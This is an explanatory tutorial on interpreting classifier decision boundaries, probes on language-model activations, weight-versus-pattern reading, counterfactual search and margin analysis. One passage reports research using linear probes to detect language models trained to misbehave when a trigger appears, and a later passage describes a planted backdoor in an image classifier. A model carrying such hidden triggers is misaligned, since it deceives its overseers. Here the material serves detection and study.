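# Reading a classifier's decision boundary to learn what a model has learned

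## Decision boundaries, features and internal variables

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages into spam and ordinary mail. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from examples that engineers supply, each labelled with the right class. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes the rule down, and a rule that fits the examples may differ from the one the engineers had in mind. One way to find out what the classifier has learned is to look at where its answer changes.

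A feature is a measurable property of the input, such as the number of exclamation marks in a message or the brightness of a pixel. The classifier computes a single number, the score, from the features and compares it with a fixed threshold. When there are two classes, it assigns one to inputs that score above the threshold and the other to inputs that score below it. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, and an input's distance from that boundary is its margin.

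### A toy classifier for wolves and huskies

Suppose a classifier has to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It receives two features, the length of the animal's muzzle and the brightness of the snow in the background, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Training has produced this rule:

score = 0.5 × muzzle length + 2.0 × snow brightness − 1.2

The threshold is 0. A positive score gives the answer "wolf" and a negative one "husky". (The example simplifies a well-known experiment with LIME, a method for explaining single decisions.)

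Take a photograph of a long-muzzled wolf in bright snow, with features (0.9, 0.8). Its score is 0.45 + 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.85, so the answer is "wolf", and it is correct. The score is not yet a distance: doubling all three numbers in the rule would double it to 1.70 without changing a single answer. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, √(0.5² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.06, removes that ambiguity and gives a margin of 0.85 / 2.06 = 0.41. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.8, 0.4), and getting there takes a change of 0.1 in the muzzle and 0.4 in the snow. (Some textbooks call the score itself a margin too, so it pays to check which one an author means.)

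Changing one feature at a time shows that this decision depends on snow. With the muzzle length left at 0.9, lowering the snow to 0.375 brings the score to exactly 0, and at 0.37 the answer is "husky". The photograph with that one change is a counterfactual, a changed version of an input that receives a different answer. Changing only the muzzle length can't change the answer. With the snow left at 0.8, the score is still 0.4 at a muzzle length of 0, and reaching the boundary would take a length of −0.8, which no photograph has.

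The same is true of most photographs the classifier could receive. Its decision boundary is the line where snow brightness equals 0.6 − 0.25 × muzzle length. It labels every animal a wolf when brightness is above 0.6 and a husky when brightness is below 0.35, so muzzle length matters only between those values. A photograph with a muzzle length of 0.9 and a brightness of 0.45 falls in this range and has a score of 0.15. Shortening the muzzle to 0.6 is enough to bring it to the boundary. So even with a rule this simple, the features that determine a decision can vary from input to input.

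Snow is a shortcut in this example, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the label names. The usual performance measures can miss it entirely.

| Photograph | Muzzle | Snow | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in bright snow | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | wolf |
| Wolf in thinner snow | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.60 | wolf |
| Wolf on grass | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.55 | husky |
| Husky on grass | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.60 | husky |
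| Husky on gravel | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.45 | husky |
| Husky in snow | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | wolf |

At a threshold of 0, the classifier gets four of the six right. Lowering the threshold to −0.58 trades one kind of error for another, because the classifier now labels the wolf on grass correctly but mislabels the husky on gravel as a wolf. Researchers therefore often report a figure that does not depend on the threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones. Three wolves and three huskies make nine wolf-husky pairs, and the wolf has the higher score in six of them, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67.

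Without the wolf on grass and the husky in snow, the snow classifier's AUROC rises to 1. A classifier that used only muzzles would also score 1 on the remaining four photographs, because snow and species coincide in them. The two classifiers can therefore be distinguished by their decision boundaries but not by their AUROC.

### The classifier as object and as instrument

In the example so far, the classifier sorted photographs, and the question was what it had learned. Researchers also use classifiers to study other, larger models. They leave the larger model unchanged, record the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, counts probes among the field's most widely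 used tools.

A linear probe has the same form as the wolf classifier. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It has a boundary and margins, and it can pick up shortcuts as the wolf classifier did. But its boundary is primarily a fact about the probe. Inferring something about the larger model from that boundary takes further argument, which requires knowing what the incoming numbers are.

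### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an ID number. The model then turns each ID into a vector, a long list of numbers that training has tuned to reflect what the token might mean. At this point the vector for "bat" may contain something of both meanings, the animal and the sports equipment.

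These vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020). Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that if "baseball" came earlier, the vector for "bat" can lose traces of the animal meaning. A position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, but not on later ones. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the information at each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an attention head (one of several units that run side by side in the attention part) can draw on earlier positions only at its own depth. A head in layer 3 can't use what layer 10 computes about an earlier word, so the model may have to compute the same thing again.

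No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this the centre of their description and named the running total at each position the residual stream. If h₀ is the starting vector for a token and each layer k contributes an attention output and an MLP output, then the vector after layer ℓ is

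h_ℓ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

apart from some rescaling that this simplified formula omits. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and from these scores into probabilities for the next token. In that sense a language model is itself a very large classifier. If a prompt asks for "yes" or "no", the difference between the scores of those two tokens decides which is the more probable answer, and there is a boundary where the difference is zero.

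An activation is the vector a network computes at a given layer for a given token. A 20-token prompt in a 96-layer model yields 1,920 activations in the residual stream, counting one per token after each layer, so a claim about what "the activations" contain has to name a layer and a position. The position matters because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a text and then asks a question about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text.

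In the wolf example, one number represented the muzzle and the other the snow, but the entries of a residual stream have no such labels. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no general reason to expect entry 1,047 to correspond to anything a person would recognise. Individual MLP neurons are often hard to interpret too, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular weighted combinations of all the entries. A linear probe's score is a projection onto such a direction, plus a constant.

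Researchers hope to find an internal variable along a direction, meaning a quantity that the network may compute and carry in its activations, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. They often call the structure that carries this variable a "feature", which can be confused with the input features of an ordinary classifier. Under Barez and colleagues' strict definition, an internal feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it.

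The other property is persistence. Since layers only add to the stream, information written into it stays there until a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues observe. A probe can therefore succeed by reading information that no later layer uses.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Suppose a probe predicts some property from a model's activations with high accuracy. People then tend to conclude that the model "knows" the property and acts on it. That conclusion bundles together three questions, and each needs its own evidence:

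- Dependence: which features or cues move the classifier's own score across its boundary?
- Readability: can some classifier recover the variable from the model's activations?
- Use: does the variable, as the model carries it, affect what the model does?

The wolf example can show how all three differ. Suppose a network computes muzzle length and snow brightness internally, so its activation for a photograph is the pair (muzzle, snow). It classifies a photograph as "wolf" whenever muzzle exceeds 0.5, regardless of snow. A researcher who does not know this trains a probe to predict "wolf" from the activations, using photographs in which the wolves stand in snow. The resulting probe is 0.5 × muzzle + 2.0 × snow − 1.2, the same rule given earlier in the wolf example.

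For the activation (0.9, 0.8), lowering the snow entry to 0.37 flips the probe to "husky". The network still outputs "wolf", because the muzzle-length entry, 0.9, is above 0.5. So the probe depends mainly on snow, which can be read directly from the activation but which the network doesn't use. The network does use muzzle length, which is also readable, but this probe's accuracy on snowy wolves is poor evidence of that. A researcher who reported that the probe had found the network's "wolf" variable would have identified the wrong variable.

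*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a study of classifiers that infer the intent of drones, distinguishes between information that is present in a representation and information that can be read from it. A representation encodes a variable if the two share more than some minimal amount of statistical information, a condition that almost any correlation can satisfy. Whether the variable is decodable depends on the type of classifier used to read it and on the error one tolerates. A nonlinear classifier may decode a variable that a linear one cannot. Low probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent, and Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from it among the inappropriate uses of probing.

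Use has a different kind of definition, because it refers to an intervention. In the notation of *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, a classifier f uses a variable M if, for some pair of values m₁ and m₂,

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

Here O is the observation that the classifier receives, and "do" means that someone sets M to the value rather than waiting for cases where M already has it. In the wolf example, snow and the network's answer are correlated across ordinary photographs, and a researcher can discover that the answer does not depend on snow only by setting the snow by hand. In a language model the variable of interest lies in the activations, so the researcher has to change it there. Editing the text instead would usually change many other things too.

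Philosophers make a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria by Harding (2023) for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe's success is evidence that the pattern carries the information, but does not establish that the system uses it. Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

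Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers in six open-weight language models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download), before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. A habit of answering "human" can't explain the wrong order, because it shifts the threshold equally for all texts and doesn't change their ranking. The answers apparently responded to something correlated with authorship, but in the wrong direction, rather than ignoring it.

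In Laubrock's other main task, models judged whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes recovered the truth of negated statements at or near the maximum possible score in every model, both before and after post-training. Several models nevertheless answered poorly before post-training and improved after it. Post-training changed how the models used the information to answer. A probe alone would have shown almost no difference between the models that answered well and those that did not.

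How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on language models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Simple linear probes identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. That may be enough for an alarm, which requires only a readable signal, but it leaves open whether the model uses that signal. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that projections onto many different directions would separate them. If so, the high AUROC does not show that the probe's direction represents danger or deceit in particular.

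## Reading the weights of a linear classifier

A linear classifier has one weight per feature, and the vector of these weights, w, determines which way its decision boundary faces. The classifier's score is w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the features and b is a constant. If the threshold is 0 and p and q are two points on the boundary, then w·p + b and w·q + b are both zero. Subtracting one from the other gives w·(p − q) = 0, which means w is perpendicular to p − q. Since p and q could be any two points on the boundary, w is perpendicular to every line in it.

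In the wolf example, the boundary drops by 1 unit of snow for every 4 units of muzzle length, so it runs along (4, −1). The weight vector (0.5, 2.0) is perpendicular to the boundary, since 0.5 × 4 + 2.0 × (−1) = 0. The shortest move to the boundary is therefore along the weight vector. For the wolf in bright snow, that move was (−0.1, −0.4), which is −0.2 times the weight vector.

The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. Reading the weights as a ranking, with snow four times as important as the muzzle, only makes sense because both features run from 0 to 1. Suppose a muzzle length of 1 on this scale is 10 centimetres. To give the same answers, the classifier needs a muzzle weight of 0.05 if lengths are in centimetres, or 5 if they are in metres, which is larger than the 2.0 for snow.

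Researchers therefore often standardise features before training, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how far its values typically lie from the mean. A weight then gives the change in score for a change of one standard deviation. Multiplying an existing weight by the feature's standard deviation converts it to this scale. Across the six photographs in the earlier table, the standard deviations are 0.27 for muzzles and 0.31 for snow, so the weights become 0.14 and 0.62. But standardised weights depend on the photographs as well as on the classifier. In a summer collection where the standard deviation of snow brightness was only 0.05, the same classifier's standardised snow weight would be 0.10, below that of the muzzle.

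### Correlated features

Suppose the data set records snow brightness in two identical columns. Weights of 2 and 0 on these columns give every training photograph the same score as weights of 1 and 1, or of 5 and −3. Someone who looked at one weight at a time might conclude that snow matters a great deal, not at all, or in the opposite direction, although the two weights add up to 2 in every case. Real features rarely match exactly, but when two nearly do, chance variation in the training sample can determine how the weight is split between them.

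Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective, and the penalty is larger for some of these divisions than for others. An L2 penalty sums the squares of the weights, giving 2 for (1, 1), 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (5, −3), so an even split has the lowest penalty. An L1 penalty sums their absolute values, giving 2 for both (1, 1) and (2, 0). It therefore doesn't distinguish between those two when the columns are exact copies, but with near copies it tends to put all the weight on whichever column predicts slightly better in the sample. A zero weight under an L1 penalty is therefore poor evidence that a feature is uninformative, and a modest weight under an L2 penalty may belong to a strong cue whose weight is split across several columns.

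### Weights and patterns

Correlation can also put a large weight on a feature that carries no information about the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) wrote about this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* for researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of the brain. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

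Their simplest example has two measurement channels:

x₁ = s + d  
x₂ = d

Here s is the signal that differs between the classes, and d is a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, that both channels pick up. Let s be +1 in one class and −1 in the other, equally often, and let d be Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 4, independent of the class. x₂ alone carries no information about the class. But x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) is always right.

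A recording with s = −1 and d = 3 has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. Using x₁ alone would put it in the positive class, but the score is 2 − 3 = −1, which correctly puts it in the negative class. The weight on x₂ is as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁ because subtracting x₂ cancels the heartbeat. The heartbeat shifts both channels by the same amount, so it moves recordings parallel to the boundary, x₁ = x₂, and never across it.

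To find where the signal lies, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, 1 + 4 = 5 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The other entries hold their covariance, a measure of how much they vary together, which is 4 because they share the heartbeat. The product is

[[5, 4], [4, 4]] × (1, −1) = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0)

Each entry of the result is the covariance of one feature with the score. (In general one also divides by the variance of the score, which is 1 here.) Haufe and colleagues call the result an activation pattern and the weight vector an extraction filter. The pattern (1, 0) correctly places the signal in x₁ alone. They note that one could infer from the weights alone only that at least one of the two channels contains the signal.

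An uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class averages differ only in x₁, but the noise in the two channels is correlated in a way that gives the best linear classifier weights proportional to (1, 2).

They also ran a simulation with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. The weights of a logistic regression classifier, averaged over 100 data sets, correlated at only 0.44 with the true location of the signal. L1 regularisation raised this to 0.65 and L2 regularisation to 0.76, while patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. With or without regularisation, the weights were large in a corner of the channel grid that contained the distractor but no signal. These weights were also stable across data sets, so they would have passed a significance test.

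The weights still correctly describe what moves the score. Lowering x₂ from 3 to 1.9 in the recording above changes the answer, so the classifier does depend on x₂, but it is a mistake to infer from this that x₂ contains the signal.

Patterns can lead to the opposite mistake, because they can make a feature look important when the classifier ignores it. Removing the wolf on grass and the husky in snow from the wolf example leaves four photographs. For a classifier that uses only muzzle length, with weights (1, 0), multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of those photographs gives a pattern of about (0.065, 0.063). The value for snow is almost as large as the value for muzzle length, although changing the snow can't change any of the classifier's answers. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern also highlights anything correlated with the variable under study. A pattern therefore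 can't show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut.

### Three ways to choose a direction

So far the weights were given, but in practice a researcher starts with labelled examples and has to choose a method, called an estimator, for turning them into a direction. Three estimators are common, and they can give quite different directions for the same data.

The difference of means is the average of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. In the heartbeat example, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0), which points along x₁. Scoring recordings along this direction therefore uses only x₁. A positive recording is then classified correctly whenever d is above −1, which happens about 69% of the time.

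Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix. The textbook version uses the covariance within each class. In this example that matrix is [[4, 4], [4, 4]], which has no inverse, because within a class both channels vary only with the heartbeat. The covariance of all the data together does have one, and it gives

[[5, 4], [4, 4]]⁻¹ × (2, 0) = (2, −2)

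This is the direction of the perfect classifier. When both matrices have an inverse, they give the same direction. Multiplying the LDA weights by the covariance matrix undoes the inverse and returns the difference of means, which is therefore the LDA classifier's pattern.

Logistic regression turns each score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable, rather than starting from the averages. Here its weights also point in the direction (1, −1), but without regularisation they keep growing during training, because doubling the weights of a classifier that gets every label right makes those labels more probable.

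| Estimator | Direction in the example | Correct answers | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 69% | Along which features do the classes differ on average? |
| LDA | (1, −1) | 100% | Which weighted sum best separates two classes whose examples scatter in the same way? |
| Logistic regression | (1, −1) | 100% | Which weighted sum best predicts the label, whatever shape the classes have? |

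LDA is the best possible classifier when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. If that covariance is also the same in every direction, LDA and the difference of means coincide, as Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out. Braun computed all three directions from the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open-weight language model. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and he used 250 pairs of examples for each behaviour he studied. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 activations of that size has no inverse, so LDA needs some regularisation there, while the difference of means needs only two averages. (Which direction detects a property best in a language model, or steers it best, is a matter for experiment.)

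An L2 penalty can move a classifier gradually from one of these directions to another. In the formula Haufe and colleagues give for LDA with a penalty of strength λ, λ is added to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix before it is inverted. In the heartbeat example, this makes the weights proportional to (1, −4/(4 + λ)). Setting λ = 0 gives the perfect classifier. At λ = 4 the weights are proportional to (1, −0.5), which leaves half of the heartbeat in the score, and the classifier gets 84% right. When λ is very large, the weights approach the difference of means and accuracy approaches 69%. The weights look more like the pattern as the penalty grows, but only because the classifier cancels less of the noise. This may partly explain why L2 regularisation brought the weights closer to the true pattern in the simulation. Haufe and colleagues recommend regularisation when data are scarce,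 but not as a way to make weights readable.

### The pneumonia model

Reading a model's terms one by one has prevented at least one dangerous mistake. In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat as outpatients. The models predicted a patient's probability of dying. Neural networks were the most accurate, reaching an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system learned explicit rules, so anyone could question its rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

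According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account, the researchers showed the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The project needed to know patients' risk before treatment, but the data recorded only what happened afterward. If a model had used this rule to keep asthmatics out of hospital, they would have lost the care that had lowered their death rate.

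The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing a single weight to zero or to a positive value.

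Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). It covers 14,199 patients, each described by 46 features. They used a generalised additive model, which replaces each weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + a few terms for pairs of features

The score is the logarithm of the odds of death. Because the terms are added together, a doctor can see from a feature's graph what it contributes at every value, apart from any pair terms. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. They also found lower risks, which the original project had not recognised, for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients, too, had received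 earlier or more aggressive care.

Whether the asthma term is an error depends on what the model is for. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict outcomes under usual care, which includes the intensive care that asthmatics get.

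A readable model still describes correlations. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the remaining graphs. Deleting the asthma column before training is therefore a doubtful fix, because the model could partly replace it with wheezing, another of the 46 features.

### Models that people can read by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that models used for decisions with serious consequences should, as a rule, be designed to be interpretable from the start. In her view, explaining a black box after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm.

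Slides of the same title by Rudin (2021) define a black box as a formula that is proprietary or too complicated to understand. An interpretable model obeys field-specific constraints that make its computations easier to follow. Her example is Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. If the formula is short and public, a prisoner or a lawyer can recompute the score and find a typing error.

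Readable models may be less accurate, and inaccurate predictions harm people too. Caruana and colleagues describe this trade-off as common. The 1990s project's cautious choice of model lowered its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.77, which means about nine more wrongly ranked pairs of patients in every 100. But the trade-off largely disappeared on the data set that Caruana's team reanalysed. The additive model reached 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees. This supports Rudin's position for tables of named medical measurements, but it doesn't show whether an additive model would have closed the much larger gap on the other data set.

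Size is a harder problem for her proposal. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms and matched the best of the less readable methods, with an AUROC of 0.78. People can't realistically study 4,000 graphs, so the researchers illustrated the model with three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. With a model this large, people need explanations of single decisions, just as they do with less readable models. These explanations are exact, though, because the score is the sum of all the terms.

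Rudin's advice also helps only someone who can still choose the model. A researcher studying what an existing image classifier or language model has learned must work with a nonlinear function of pixels or tokens, which has no single weight vector to read.

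## Finding the boundary of a nonlinear classifier

The boundary of a nonlinear classifier can bend, so no single vector is perpendicular to all of it. A researcher can only find points on the boundary one at a time, and the point a search finds depends on where the search starts, which changes it allows and how it measures distance.

A small example with a known answer can be used to check the methods. Let the score be x₁² + x₂² − 1 and the threshold 0. The boundary is then a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with negative scores inside and positive ones outside. For the input (2, 0), the nearest boundary point is (1, 0) and the margin is 1.

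### Bisection

The simplest method starts from two inputs that receive different answers. The researcher tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half of the line whose ends receive different answers, and repeats. Between (2, 0) and (0, 0.6), the midpoint is (1, 0.3). Its score is 0.09, so it is on the same side as (2, 0), and the crossing must lie between (1, 0.3) and (0, 0.6). Ten halvings shrink the remaining stretch to less than a thousandth of the original line. In this example, the search converges on (0.95, 0.32), which is 1.10 away from (2, 0). The nearest boundary point is 1 away, but the search missed it because it followed only one line.

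A line can also cross the boundary several times, and bisection finds only one of the crossings. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) took a network that classifies images as ships or planes and followed its output along straight lines between images. Most of the lines were simple, but 11% of those between correctly classified ships left the "ship" region and came back. Bisection would miss these crossings because the network classifies both ends of the line as ships.

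With more than two classes, a midpoint can fall into a third class. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) describes a bisection algorithm that abandons the pair when this happens. Otherwise, the algorithm stops once the probabilities of the two classes are almost equal, for example within 0.0001 of each other.

### The nearest boundary point

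Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call a point on the boundary a flip point. To find the one closest to an input x, they solve an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖z − x‖ over all z, subject to score_A(z) = score_B(z), with no other class scoring higher at z

Here A is the class that x receives and B is the alternative. An algorithm can stop at a boundary point that is closer to x than its neighbours are but is not the closest overall. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried several algorithms, which almost always reached the same point. For fewer than 5% of images, one family found a closer point. However, their network received only 200 numbers per image, which they note makes the closest point easier to find.

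DeepFool, an algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, is a faster approximation. It uses the gradient, the vector of rates at which the score changes with each input feature. (Gradients also serve to attribute decisions to features.) Each step treats the score as if it were linear and moves to where that linear score would be zero:

new x = x − (score / ‖gradient‖²) × gradient

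For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector, so a single step lands exactly on the boundary. With the circle, the gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂) and the step has to be repeated:

| Point | Score | Gradient | Change in x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3 | (4, 0) | −0.75 |
| (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | (2.5, 0) | −0.225 |
| (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | (2.05, 0) | −0.0247 |
| (1.0003, 0) | 0.0006 | | |

This is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. All four points are still outside the circle, so the classifier's answer has not changed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total move by 1.02, which here takes the point to (0.98, 0), just inside the circle.

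DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the nearest point across the boundary, but the distance to any point it does find there is an upper limit on the margin. For GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, the average change it found was 0.19% of the length of the image vector, so most photographs probably lie very close to a boundary.

After the first step, score / ‖gradient‖ is only a rough estimate of the distance. In the circle example it gives 0.75 instead of 1. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found much larger errors in their ship-and-plane network. The estimate was about half the true distance for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and for others it was too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. Following the same direction until the predicted class changed worked much better, with distances averaging 1.06 times that of the closest flip point. For 7% of the images, however, this path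 left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

### Searching with answers alone

A user who can see only a classifier's predictions can't run DeepFool, because it needs the gradient. Some classifiers have no useful gradient. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many decision trees, so its score changes in jumps and is flat in between.

Growing Spheres, introduced in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017), needs only the classifier's predictions. It samples random points in a small ball around the input. If any are classified differently from the input, it halves the radius and samples again until none are. It then samples in successive shells around the ball until it finds points that are classified differently, and keeps the closest one. That point usually differs from the input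 in every feature, which makes it hard to interpret. A second stage therefore restores features to their original values one by one, starting with the smallest change, for as long as the prediction stays different from the input's.

Laugel and colleagues tried this on a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether an online article would be shared more than 1,400 times. The forest predicted that one article would not be popular. Two changes were enough to reverse that prediction: adding 2,016 shares to the least-shared Mashable article it referred to, and raising a measure of its keywords' popularity by 913. This result describes how the forest, whose AUROC was only 0.70, classifies the article, and doesn't show that the changes would make the article popular.

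The result is a counterfactual, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) proposed giving such examples to people affected by automated decisions. Their method searches for an input that is close to the original and has a score near a chosen target. It measures closeness by adding up the absolute changes in the features, and this choice affects the explanation. For the wolf in bright snow, the nearest boundary point in ordinary distance changes both features, the muzzle by 0.1 and the snow by 0.4, for a total of 0.5. Changing only the snow reaches the boundary with a total of 0.425, so the best explanation by the sum of changes involves snow alone.

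Another option is to fit a linear classifier to a small part of the boundary and read its weights. LIME samples around the input it explains, which may be far from any boundary. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, first find a boundary point, then sample on both sides of it. They argue that someone refused a mortgage wants to know what would have changed the decision, not what would have moved the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61.

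The weights of such a fit hold only locally. On the circle, they point along x₁ near (1, 0) and along x₂ near (0, 1). Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also followed straight lines between flip points to check whether their network's boundary was flat. If it had been, the two classes would have stayed tied along each line, but they didn't. A local fit should therefore come with a check of how often it agrees with the classifier on new points nearby.

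### Two-dimensional maps

A map could show many boundary crossings at once, but projecting the input space onto fewer dimensions loses information. In the circle example, projecting onto x₁ sends the points (0, 0) and (0, 2) to the same point, even though the classifier assigns them to different classes.

*DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2020) reduces this problem by measuring the distance between two images partly by how much the class probabilities change along the line between them. A standard algorithm then arranges the images on a plane so that close ones stay together. DeepView colours the background by converting a grid of points on the plane back into images and running the classifier on them.

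This last conversion can only be approximate, because each position on the plane stands for many possible images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the map's colours matched the network's predictions for 99.5% of the images used to build the conversion, but for only 83.3% of other images. The colours between the dots are therefore less reliable than the dots. Distances on the map also aren't margins, because they depend on changes in both the image and the classifier's output.

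Maps are more useful for finding places to investigate. In one, Schulz and colleagues found a small area classified as "car" inside the "ship" region, though the images in it still looked like ships. They also planted a backdoor, a small pattern that triggers a wrong answer, in the training data of a clothing classifier. The classifier was 90% accurate on clean images, so its accuracy was little indication of the backdoor. On the map, some items classified as trousers appeared next to the bags. These items were bags with the pattern in one corner.

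### What distances reveal

We can test which features a classifier uses by measuring the distance to the boundary when the input may change in only some directions. For the wolf in bright snow, the distance is 1.7 when only muzzle length may change, four times the 0.425 when only the snow may change. The snow has the smaller margin because its weight is larger. The same measurement works for a network whose weights can't be read directly.

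Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, first tested this on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 points with 100 dimensions each. One direction separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers, which classified all the test points correctly. They then measured its margins with a version of DeepFool that could move points only in chosen directions.

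| Directions allowed | Median margin |
|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 |
| All 99 noise directions together | 12.36 |
| Three random directions | 27.90 |
| Three random noise directions | 102.0 |

Even when the search could combine 99 noise directions, it had to go about five times as far to reach the boundary as it did along the single informative direction. In the table, three random directions give an intermediate margin because they overlap slightly with the informative one, and this margin reveals little about either. To see a clear contrast in margins, a researcher needs directions that roughly match the features the network uses.

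For images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins at different spatial frequencies, from low (broad patches of light and dark) to high (fine texture). Networks trained on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even across frequencies.

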